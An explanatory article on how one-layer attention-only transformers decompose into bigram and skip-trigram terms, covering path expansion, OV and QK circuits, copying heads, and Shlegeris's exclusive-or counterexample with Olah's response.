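# Induction heads and skip-trigrams as building blocks for explaining small transformers

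## Small attention-only transformers and how to read their weights

Induction heads and skip-trigrams are two patterns found in very small transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A skip-trigram is a rule by which an earlier token and the current token together change the odds of the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the odds of the token that followed it there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) described both in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after analysing models of one and two layers. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Rearranging a transformer's arithmetic in a particular way makes both patterns visible.

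### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, such as "is" or "ing", from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the 2021 models. A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, computes its prediction at each position using only the token there and the tokens before it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole procedure for GPT-2 in well under fifty lines of pseudocode.

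The model starts with the embedding matrix, W_E, which has one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In most of the 2021 models, each column had 768 entries, a size written d_model. A token's column becomes the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each later layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to get its input, then adds its output to the vector. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), this view of transformers has since become the common one in the field.

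Only attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, typically twelve in these models. A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update a given position, called the destination, the head computes the dot product of the destination's query with the key of each position up to and including the destination, and divides by the square root of 64 to keep the scores in a moderate range. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination.

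In a standard transformer, an MLP (a feed-forward layer) follows each attention layer and applies a non-linear function to each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

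### Taking a finished model apart

Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers in these matrices so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Nobody chooses what a given head will do. Reverse engineering means starting from the trained numbers and working out what procedure they implement. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) instead constrains a network beforehand so that its parts are readable by design.

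GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs, which makes it a hard model to start with. The earlier Distill Circuits thread had reverse engineered a vision network, but its methods did not carry over directly because that network had no attention heads. Elhage and colleagues therefore began with the smallest models and added one layer at a time. With zero layers, no information moves between positions. One layer adds attention heads that work independently of each other. Two layers allow composition, where a later head uses an earlier head's output, and induction heads depend on this.

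"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves out MLPs for two reasons. Attention heads were the new problem, and they are easier to treat cleanly without MLPs. Elhage et al. had also made much less progress on MLPs, and they call this a major weakness of the work. They were betting that patterns found in toy models would also appear in large ones. Whether they do is an empirical question that the algebra cannot settle.

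### The zero-layer model is a bigram table

A zero-layer transformer embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Written as a matrix T from tokens to logits, the entire model is

T = W_U W_E

The product has one column per current token and one row per possible next token, so its entries are scores for pairs of adjacent tokens, or bigrams. In a made-up example with three tokens and a residual stream of two numbers, the embeddings are (2, 0) for "New", (0, 2) for "York" and (−1, 0) for "is". The rows of W_U are (−1, 0) for "New", (1, −1) for "York" and (0, 1) for "is". The logit of "York" after "New" is then 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2. The table gives all nine logits, with softmax probabilities in brackets, and each of its rows is one column of T.

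| Current token | Next: "New" | Next: "York" | Next: "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | −2 (1.6%) | 2 (86.7%) | 0 (11.7%) |
| "York" | 0 (11.7%) | −2 (1.6%) | 2 (86.7%) |
| "is" | 1 (66.5%) | −1 (9.0%) | 0 (24.5%) |

After "York", this model predicts "is" with 86.7% probability, whether the text so far is "New York" or "is York". At best, such a model can match how often each token follows each other token in the training text, so its logits should approximate the logarithms of those bigram frequencies.

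The model can only approximate the full table of token pairs, because it has to store the table in compressed form. For 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, while W_E and W_U, at 768 numbers per token each, hold about 77 million in total. The toy example has the same limitation. Its embeddings have only two dimensions, and the embedding of "is" is −½ times the embedding of "New", so the "is" row of logits has to be −½ times the "New" row.

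The product W_U W_E also appears in every larger transformer, as the direct path from embedding to logits. It no longer matches the bigram statistics exactly, because other parts of the model also predict some of them. Elhage and colleagues found that it tends to cover bigrams that general grammar does not explain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Heads add up, and each one splits in two

Within a layer, no attention head depends on any other, and the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. Textbook descriptions obscure this because they usually stack the weighted averages from all twelve heads into one vector of 768 numbers and multiply it by a single output matrix. If we cut that matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one per head, then multiplying each head's vector by its own block and adding the twelve results gives exactly the same answer. The stacked version is still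 used because it runs faster.

Inside a single head, four matrices reduce to two. The value matrix and the output matrix always act one after the other, so they can be merged:

W_OV = W_O W_V

The query and key matrices only ever meet in a dot product, so they merge as well:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Each of these is a 768 × 768 matrix, though of rank 64 at most, since everything passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. If x_j is the residual stream at position j and A_ij is the attention weight from destination i to source j, the head adds to position i the vector

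h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

W_QK affects the head's output only through the weights A_ij. It determines where information comes from, and W_OV determines what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues (2021) write the head's action on the whole text as A ⊗ W_OV, where A mixes positions and W_OV acts on the vector at each position. Some other papers use row vectors, which reverses the order of every product. For example, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses W_V W_O in place of W_O W_V.

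### The path expansion of a one-layer model

A one-layer attention-only model applies three operations in turn: embed, add the output of every head, unembed. As a product, with Id for the identity (leave things as they are), this reads

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The middle bracket is a sum because the residual stream keeps the embedding and the heads only add to it. Multiplying out needs one rule, that (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD, and gives

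T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

Elhage and colleagues call this step "path expansion" because it turns the first expression, a product of layers, into the second, whose terms are complete paths from input token to output logit. The first term is the direct path, which is the bigram table from before. Each head adds one more term, so a model with twelve heads has thirteen paths, and the logits are their sum. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure earlier, for a different purpose.

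Suppose we add an attention head to the toy model. On the text "New York", the head at "York" puts 0.75 of its attention on "New" and 0.25 on "York" itself. Its matrix W_U W_OV W_E maps "New" to logit changes of +4 for "New", −2 for "York" and −2 for "is", and maps "York" to zeros. The head therefore contributes 0.75 times the changes for "New", or +3, −1.5 and −1.5. The direct path still contributes 0, −2 and 2, so the total logits are 3, −3.5 and 0.5. The model now predicts "New" with about 92% probability, up from under 12% with the direct path alone.

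Both halves of a head can now be written as tables over the vocabulary. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of each possible output token. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, lists the attention score for each pair of destination and source tokens. Because the rows and columns of both tables stand for tokens, a person can look up an entry and say what it means. The raw query, key and value vectors can't be read this way because their individual coordinates have no particular meaning.

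The two tables can be read separately, even though the attention weights multiply the OV circuit's output. Elhage and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern, which depends only on the QK circuits. The second run holds those patterns fixed, so it doesn't need the softmax inside attention, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens, computed by the OV circuits and the direct path.

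*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reads the weights of a small model this way, after training it to output the largest token in a sequence. The QK circuit gave larger tokens higher attention scores. The OV circuit had large positive entries along its diagonal, so attending to a token raised that token's logit. The direct path contributed almost nothing. The model therefore attends to the largest token and copies it. Natural text is much messier than this task, and a 50,000 × 50,000 table is far harder to interpret.

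*Legible-by-Construction* describes the QK side of attention as legible, since anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV side as opaque. This is a fair description of a deep network, where a value vector holds a dense mixture of information from many earlier layers. In a one-layer model the difference mostly disappears, because the OV circuit also starts and ends at tokens. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still builds on the same two vocabulary tables, one for QK and one for OV.

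### What the simplified equations leave out

Biases, the constants that many layers add to their outputs, matter least. They can be absorbed into the weights by giving the residual stream an extra entry that always equals one, and Ferrando and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama and OLMo omit them. Position is a little harder to handle. The 2021 models add position information just before computing queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream or the OV circuit. The attention scores still depend on position, though, and the QK table over tokens leaves out that dependence.

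Layer normalisation complicates the analysis more. Each time a layer takes input from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division can be folded into neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the vector, so no fixed matrix can replace it. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a varying multiplier on each path, and concede that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

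Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, put a number on the problem in GPT-2 small, a full model with MLPs. They credited each head with its contribution to the correct token's logit while holding the normalisation fixed, then compared that with the change in the logit when they actually subtracted the head's output. The two differed by 49% of the average true effect. After they had fine-tuned the model to run without normalisation, the error was zero, and the loss on one test set had gone from 2.79 to 2.88. Nobody should carry the 49% over to a one-layer attention-only model, where the first normalisation can be applied to the embedding columns in advance and the last one rescales all thirteen paths at a position equally. But it is a warning against trusting the same sums in larger networks. (Baroni and colleagues list the 2021 toy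 models among those trained without layer normalisation; the 2021 paper's own appendix says they had it.)

The main omission in attention-only transformers is the MLPs, which Elhage and colleagues say hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. This matches the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which at the usual proportions gives each layer 4 × d_model² parameters in its attention heads and 8 × d_model² in its MLP. The formula leaves out the embeddings, so the MLP share of all parameters is somewhat lower, especially in small models. Elhage and colleagues think the omission is more serious than the two thirds suggests, because many heads in a full model interact with MLPs and cannot be understood without them.

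The expansion breaks down at an MLP because a non-linear function of a sum does not split into a sum of separate terms. The input to the MLP's neurons can still be expanded into paths as before, and in a one-layer model each neuron's effect on the logits is also linear, but the non-linear function lies between the two. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), who find the assumptions of earlier path studies often unrealistic, use a relative of the Taylor series in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* to split a full model into paths plus a remainder. They warn that the remainder does not in general shrink to zero as one adds higher-order terms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead leaves each MLP whole, as a single node, and traces only the separate contributions that flow into it. Even for a model of just two blocks, the resulting graph has 23 connections.

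## Skip-trigrams, the pattern a single attention head can learn

A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form "A … B C". If token A appeared earlier and the current token is B, an attention head changes the logit of C as the next token. In "keep the deadline in mind", for example, the earlier "keep" and the current "in" make "mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues call A the source, B the destination and C the out token. They describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as a bigram model plus several skip-trigram models. The direct path supplies the bigram model, and the attention heads supply the skip-trigram models.

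Each skip-trigram has two numbers, one from each of the head's vocabulary tables. The QK entry for B and A is the attention score that "in" gives to "keep". The OV entry for A and C is the amount by which full attention to "keep" would change the logit of "mind". The actual attention weight depends on the score for "keep" and on the scores for the other tokens in the text. If the weight is 0.5 and the OV entry is 6, the head adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the logit of "mind". OV entries can also be negative, in which case an earlier A makes C less likely.

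Any number of tokens can come between A and B, including none. C has to follow B directly, because the model only predicts the next token.

### Reading skip-trigrams from the weights

Elhage and colleagues find skip-trigrams by fixing a source token, then listing the destination tokens with the largest QK entries for that source and the out tokens with the largest OV entries. Each pairing of a destination with an out token gives one skip-trigram. For the source "perfect", *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on the 2021 paper, lists the destinations "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" and the out tokens "perfect", "super", "absolute" and "pure". These make sixteen skip-trigrams, from "perfect … are perfect" to "perfect … provides pure". Of the four out tokens, "perfect" gets the largest boost.

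With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every head has 50,000 possible source tokens, so the researchers needed a way to rank them. Schoeninger, who wrote up the paper for a reading group at the company Oxen.ai, reports that they multiplied a source token's largest QK entry by its largest OV entry and by the token's frequency raised to the power 0.1. The exponent is so small that a token 1,000 times rarer than another with the same entries still scores about half as much, so rare tokens with strong effects can reach the top.

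On the QK side, the method lists destinations by the score each gives to one source, but softmax compares the scores that one destination gives to different sources, so a destination high on the list may pay the source little attention. Suppose "is" gives a score of 5 to all ten tokens in a text, including "perfect", while "are" gives 4 to "perfect" and 0 to the other nine. "Is" comes higher on the list for "perfect" but puts only 10% of its attention there, while "are" puts 86%. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and see no clearly right way to normalise the scores.

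Small entries can also be misleading. If two heads could do the same job for a given source token, one may have a weight of zero because the other already does it. So if a skip-trigram is missing from one head, the model may still have it in another.

### Examples from the 2021 models

The table lists some of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found. The two Python rows and the `<tbody>` row follow Schoeninger's transcription.

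| Source | Destination | Out token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | Israel's parliament is the Knesset |
| "lambda" | `$\` | "lambda" | `$\lambda` is LaTeX code for a Greek letter |
| "nbsp" | `>&` | "nbsp" | `&nbsp;` is HTML code for a non-breaking space |
| `<tbody>` | `<` | "td" | The body of an HTML table contains `td` cells |
| "open" | a comma | "rb" or "wb" | Python's `open` takes a file mode after the file name |
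| new line, two tabs | new line, one tab | "else", "elif" or "except" | These Python keywords often follow the end of an indented block |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | The name recurs without a space in front |

The last row depends on how the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, handles spaces. It usually attaches a space to the word after it, so " Ralph" is a single token. When the name starts a paragraph or follows an opening quotation mark, it has no space before it, and the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in such words. At "R" they attend back to complete words that would fit, such as " Ralph", and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues regard this as a special case in which a one-layer model imitates an induction head, which needs two layers.

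The indentation row also depends on the tokenizer. The tokenizer merges a run of white space into one token, so a single token can represent how far a line is indented. With a different tokenizer, the same text would lead to different skip-trigrams.

Elhage and colleagues picked these examples because they are striking, but also published unselected lists of the largest entries. They recommend typing puzzling entries into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions, since some make sense only to a reader with the right knowledge. The entries come from the model, but the right-hand column is a person's interpretation, and the 2021 paper words it cautiously, saying that the LaTeX row "appears to be" the model learning LaTeX.

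### Bigrams, trigrams and skip-grams

*State space models can express n-gram languages* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues) defines an n-gram model as one in which the probability of the next word depends only on the last n − 1 words. A bigram model uses the last word, and a trigram model uses the last two in order. The trigram "keep in mind" applies only if "keep" comes immediately before "in", but the source of a skip-trigram can be anywhere in the context, which was 2,048 tokens long in the 2021 models. A skip-trigram also doesn't determine a probability by itself, since its effect on the logit is added to those of the direct path and the other heads.

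*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, on the website of Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, calls the skip-trigram "keep … in mind" strictly worse than the ordinary trigram because it can easily misfire, but one head can implement it. The glossary also describes how a model could complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" without storing where the tower is. The bigram table makes all place names more likely after "in", and the skip-trigram "Eiffel … in Paris" picks one of them. But the same rule also makes "Paris" more likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Colosseum is in".

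The name "skip-trigram" comes from "skip-gram", which Mikolov and colleagues used in a paper on word embeddings. Their skip-gram model learns a vector for each word by predicting the words near it. It links pairs of words, and the predicted word need not come next.

### Why one head makes systematic errors

A table with a separate entry for every combination of source, destination and out token would need 50,000³ entries, or 125 trillion. A head has only its two tables of pairs. If we treat the attention weight as a function of the source a and the destination b alone, the head's effect on the logit of c is

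f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

Here f₁ is the attention weight, which comes from the QK circuit, and f₂ is the OV entry. Neither factor depends on both b and c, so the destination can only scale all of a source's logit changes together. Destinations that attend equally to the same source get the same changes.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head that raises both must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In the invented numbers below, "in" and "at" each put half of their attention on "keep", whose OV entries are +6 for both "mind" and "bay", so the head adds 3 in all four cases. The direct path has its own entry for each pair of current and next tokens, so it can subtract 3 from the two wrong combinations.

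| Current token | Next token | Head's effect if "keep" came earlier | Direct-path correction | Total with "keep" | Total without "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | "mind" | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| "in" | "bay" | +3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| "at" | "mind" | +3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| "at" | "bay" | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

In texts that contain "keep", the correction removes the error completely. But the direct path depends only on the current token, so the correction also applies in every text without "keep", where it divides the odds of "bay" after "in", relative to any unaffected token, by about 20. The corresponding correction for "at mind" does little harm, because that phrase hardly ever occurs. "In bay" does occur, for instance in instructions to leave a car in bay 4, and the model would predict it less accurately. Training would therefore tend to produce a smaller correction that leaves part of the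 error in place.

Nanda's glossary gives another example, in which "one … two three" and "one … four five" together force "one … four three". It also gives a better repair, which is to store the two skip-trigrams in different heads with different OV circuits. One head can then attend from "two" to "one" and raise "three", while another attends from "four" to "one" and raises "five". But *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* points out that a model can't give each skip-trigram its own head when there are more skip-trigrams with the same source than there are heads.

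A head can sometimes get around the limit by attending partly to the destination token. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) constructs a head that outputs where three people were born and where they live. Each prompt has two tokens, a name and either "born_in" or "lives_in", and the head attends equally to both. Its OV entries are as follows.

| Attended token | Change for "Malaysia" | Change for "Singapore" |
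|---|---|---|
| "Astrid" | 0 | 0 |
| "Bernard" | 0 | 4 |
| "Colin" | 4 | 0 |
| "born_in" | 0 | 2 |
| "lives_in" | 2 | 0 |

For "Astrid born_in", the logits are 0 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore. For "Astrid lives_in", they are 1 and 0. Both answers are right. Astrid's row contains only zeros, so these logits come entirely from the defaults for "born_in" and "lives_in". Bernard's and Colin's rows have large enough values to override the defaults, and the head gets all six facts right. It would fail for a fourth person who was born in Malaysia and lived in Singapore. With these defaults, that person's row would have to favour Malaysia after "born_in" and Singapore after "lives_in", but its values are the same in both cases.

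Wong adds that researchers usually test factual recall only on pairs that occur in the data, because there are far too many nonsense pairs, such as "Malaysia born_in", to try. Similarly, a test that checks only whether "mind" is the top prediction after "keep … in" would miss the extra probability on "bay", which is visible in the weights.

Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs, though they think the tradeoff probably helps the model overall. They often found such bugs, and present finding them as an early example of using interpretability to understand a model's failures. They did not measure how much the bugs increase prediction loss, or whether larger models have them.

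### Copying heads

Many of the skip-trigrams above have the same source and out token. In the 2021 one-layer models, most heads used a large share of their capacity for this kind of copying. The OV circuit of a copying head raises the logit of the token the head attends to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuit limits where this happens, since a destination attends mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, "perfect" is a likely word after "is" or "looks", so those destinations attend to an earlier "perfect".

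This makes the model more likely to predict words that have already appeared in the text. Elhage and colleagues count it as a very primitive form of in-context learning, because information in the prompt improves the prediction without any change to the weights. But the method is crude. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives the made-up sentence "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot", where the right next word is "day". A copying head would raise the probability of "dog" instead, because "dog" appears earlier and "hot dog" is a common phrase, though the direct path and other heads might still prevent the mistake. An induction head copies more selectively, because it copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

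Nobody can check 2.5 billion OV entries one by one, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary of how far a head copies. They used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens, v, that M only rescales:

M v = λ v

If the eigenvalue λ is real and positive, attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, so it describes two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. A positive eigenvalue then means, roughly, that tokens in each set raise the logits of their own set and lower those of the other.

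Finding the eigenvalues of M directly would be very slow because it is a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix. But M is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, and multiplying these in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. A common summary of the eigenvalues is their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if they are all positive and close to 0 if positive and negative ones balance.

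Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found a similar mix in untrained heads, but many heads in the trained one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the model's 12 heads were copying to a significant degree, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying because they are so unlikely to arise by chance. They aren't proof. In this made-up OV table for two tokens, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1:

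| Attended token | Change for "cat" | Change for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +4 | −2 |
| "dog" | +3 | −1 |

Attending to "dog" lowers "dog" and raises "cat", which is the opposite of copying. This is possible because the two eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), point in almost the same direction rather than at right angles. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal, here 4 − 1 = 3. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but an individual token can still lower its own.

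One can also look at the diagonal directly, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser count only requires the token's own logit to be among the few it raises most, which allows for variants with a capital letter or a leading space. All of these tests led to the same conclusion in the 2021 models, but Elhage and colleagues considered none of them fully reliable and kept the eigenvalues as their working measure.

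Part of the difficulty is that copying has no sharp definition. In slightly larger models, the same researchers often saw heads that help with pronouns and verb forms by copying some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens.

### Heads that attend by position

A few heads in the one-layer models attend mainly by position. One head in the 2021 paper attends to the current or previous token, largely regardless of what those tokens are. The table of QK entries between tokens can't explain such a head because it leaves out position.

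The position vectors that go into the queries and keys consist of sine and cosine pairs, (sin ωn, cos ωn) for position n and frequency ω. Moving one position forward rotates a pair by the angle ω, and W_QK can rotate the query's pair back by ω. The dot product between destination i and source j is then cos(ω(i − 1 − j)), which is largest at j = i − 1, the previous token. A single frequency would also give peaks at other, regularly spaced positions, but adding several frequencies makes the peak at the previous token stand out.

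A head that always attends to the previous token comes close to an ordinary trigram but doesn't match it. After "keep in", the head adds an amount that depends on "keep" and the out token, and the direct path adds an amount that depends on "in" and the out token. No term depends on all three tokens, so the head adds the same amount to "mind" after "keep at" as it does after "keep in".

### What it means to understand a one-layer model

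Twelve heads have 24 expanded tables, and the direct path adds one more. Each table has 2.5 billion entries, for a total of 62.5 billion, although the model stores only about 79 million numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe the expanded weights as "a giant pile of cards" and the one-layer model as a "compressed Chinese room", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules.

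"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claims only a limited understanding of the model, comparing it to understanding a very large linear regression or knowing what it means to query a large database. Each entry in the model's bigram and skip-trigram tables refers to particular tokens, and the arithmetic that combines the entries is known, so no part of the algorithm remains mysterious. But there are far too many entries to keep in mind, and a stronger understanding would require a good summary of them.

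Wong's example suggests that even a single entry can be hard to interpret. The table of OV entries for Astrid, Bernard and Colin doesn't look like the facts it encodes, and Astrid's row doesn't show where she lives. If a layer has more capacity than its task needs, infinitely many tables produce the same answers. A skip-trigram read from the weights does describe what the head adds to a logit, but the purpose of that addition may depend on how several entries combine.

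Later researchers have tried to make similar tables for larger models, where most heads read from earlier layers rather than directly from token embeddings. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* replaces the tokens with learned features. These are directions in the residual stream, found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder, that are likely to have one meaning each. For layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the resulting connections were often at least somewhat meaningful, and the OV circuits were generally easier to interpret than the QK circuits.

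*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from attempts at Anthropic to find the natural units of attention in larger models. The team first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an existing attention layer, with a penalty that favoured giving each independent skip-trigram its own head. Some of the new heads implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction. But the results were messy, and the team suspected that they had not trained the layer well.

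Their next method split one layer of an 18-layer model into 100,000 features, each with its own mixture of attention patterns from the layer's heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the method usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This is moderate evidence that the model spreads single functions over several heads, in which case a head-by-head list of skip-trigrams would split each function into pieces.

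Jermyn and colleagues also grouped features that shared an attention pattern. A skip-trigram needs to move only one dimension of information, while copying needs many, so they expected many small groups and a few large ones. They found a smooth spread of group sizes instead, with no gap between skip-trigrams and copying.

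## Whether a one-layer transformer is a set of skip-trigrams

When Elhage and colleagues call a one-layer attention-only model a bigram model plus several skip-trigram models, they could mean three things. On an exact reading, every such model is a sum of bigram and skip-trigram terms written in another form. On an approximate reading, models trained on real text come close to such a sum. On a practical reading, which claims least, a researcher can learn something useful about the model from the largest entries in the tables. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, showed in 2023 that the exact reading is false. There is limited evidence on the approximate and practical readings.

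### Every token in the text affects the attention weights

The factored form f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c) leaves out the other tokens in the text, which also enter the softmax. Let s(b, a) be the QK entry for destination b and source a, and let the text so far be a₁, …, aₙ, where aₙ is b itself. Leaving position aside, one head changes the logit of c by

Σ_j [exp s(b, a_j) / Σ_k exp s(b, a_k)] · OV(a_j, c)

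Each numerator in the attention softmax belongs to one source token, but every token in the text adds to the denominator. Another token can therefore draw attention away from A and weaken the skip-trigram "A … B C", even if it has no effect of its own on C. A footnote in the 2021 paper includes the caveat that the attention pattern technically depends on all possible source tokens.

Two heads can both have the skip-trigram "A … B C" and still respond differently when A is repeated. Suppose that each head, at B, attends only to A and to a marker at the start of the text. The first head's QK entries are 10 for A and 0 for the marker, so a single A gets 99.995% of the attention and a second A makes almost no difference. The second head's entries are 0 for A and 5 for the marker, so one A gets 0.7% of the attention, two get 1.3% between them and ten get 6.3%. The second head's effect on C therefore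 grows almost in proportion to the number of times A appears.

### The exclusive-or counterexample

Shlegeris's example has only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the fourth letter from the first three. The fourth letter is T if either the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both (an exclusive-or). Neither of the first two letters helps on its own, since A, B, C and D each appear in one string ending in T and one ending in F.

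A set of skip-trigrams can only add up a separate contribution from each earlier letter. Let u(x) be the amount by which the first letter x favours T over F, v(y) the same for the second letter y, and k the contribution of Q itself through the bigram table. The model predicts T if u(x) + v(y) + k is positive and F if it is negative. To get all four strings right, it needs

- AC: u(A) + v(C) + k > 0
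- BD: u(B) + v(D) + k > 0
- AD: u(A) + v(D) + k < 0
- BC: u(B) + v(C) + k < 0

Adding the lines for AC and BD gives u(A) + u(B) + v(C) + v(D) + 2k > 0. Adding the lines for AD and BC shows that the same sum must be less than zero. So no choice of u, v and k works, even if the rules take account of each letter's position. An additive model can get three of the four strings right, but if all four are equally common, its average prediction loss can't be lower than that of a model that always gives T and F 50% each.

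One attention head can't solve the task either. Its score for T over F is a weighted average of OV entries plus k. Multiplying this by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, preserves its sign and again gives a sum with a separate term for each letter, so the same contradiction follows. With two heads there are two different denominators, so the argument no longer applies.

Shlegeris's two-headed solution uses attention scores of plus and minus 100,000, which make attention all-or-nothing. The smaller invented scores below, all for the destination Q, also work.

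| Token attended to | Head 1: score | Head 1: OV effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: OV effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none | 8 | none |
| B | 8 | none | 0 | none |
| C | 4 | T +6 | 4 | F +6 |
| D | 4 | F +6 | 4 | T +6 |
| Q | 0 | none | 0 | none |

After "ACQ", the exponentials of head 1's scores are 1 for A, 54.6 for C and 1 for Q. C therefore gets 54.6 / 56.6 = 96.5% of the attention, and the head adds 0.965 × 6 = 5.79 to the logit of T. After "BCQ", the exponential for B is 2,981, which cuts C's share to 1.8% and the head's effect to 0.11. Head 2 does the opposite, so it is active when the first letter is B.

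| Text so far | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds | Logit of T minus logit of F | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | T +5.79 | F +0.11 | +5.68 | T |
| ADQ | F +5.79 | T +0.11 | −5.68 | F |
| BCQ | T +0.11 | F +5.79 | −5.68 | F |
| BDQ | F +0.11 | T +5.79 | +5.68 | T |

If T and F are the only options, the right letter gets 99.7% every time.

A list of skip-trigrams would misrepresent this model. It would contain "C … Q T" from head 1 and "C … Q F" from head 2, which seem to cancel out. The first letter, A or B, decides which of them applies, but neither letter has an OV effect in either head. The 2021 paper's ranking multiplies a QK entry by an OV entry, so it would put both letters at the bottom.

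Longer rules, such as "A … C … Q T", would solve this task. But Shlegeris argues that for rules of any fixed length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something those rules can't express. He also thinks ordinary training would probably find the two-headed solution easily, though he gives no training results.

### Competition for attention

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, called the example clarifying and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared this to competition between proteins, which bind to some molecules more readily than to others. A protein with a high binding affinity can block another from binding, but a table of affinities still describes both correctly. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that this competition could produce the behaviour in the example. He added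 that "independent" in the 2021 paper referred to separate heads, not to separate skip-trigrams within a head.

This leaves little disagreement about the mathematics. Shlegeris still objects to the 2021 paper's claim that all the parameters are now "contextualized and understandable". For him, that would mean being able to say what role a parameter plays without looking at the other parameters or the data. He imagines a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. Its skip-trigrams would be harmful in Python code, so the head attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing when it finds them. Someone reading only its skip-trigrams wouldn't learn that it switches off in Python files. Shlegeris didn't want to rule out such mechanisms without evidence.

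Olah wants explanations that don't depend too closely on the data, because he cares most about whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training. By analogy, a table of binding affinities can predict what happens in an unusual mixture of proteins, but a list of which proteins block which in practice may not. Early in his time at Anthropic, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he began to find a partial explanation. It failed when he went back to the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things. He had similar worries about work on causal scrubbing, a Redwood method that tests explanations on a chosen set of inputs.

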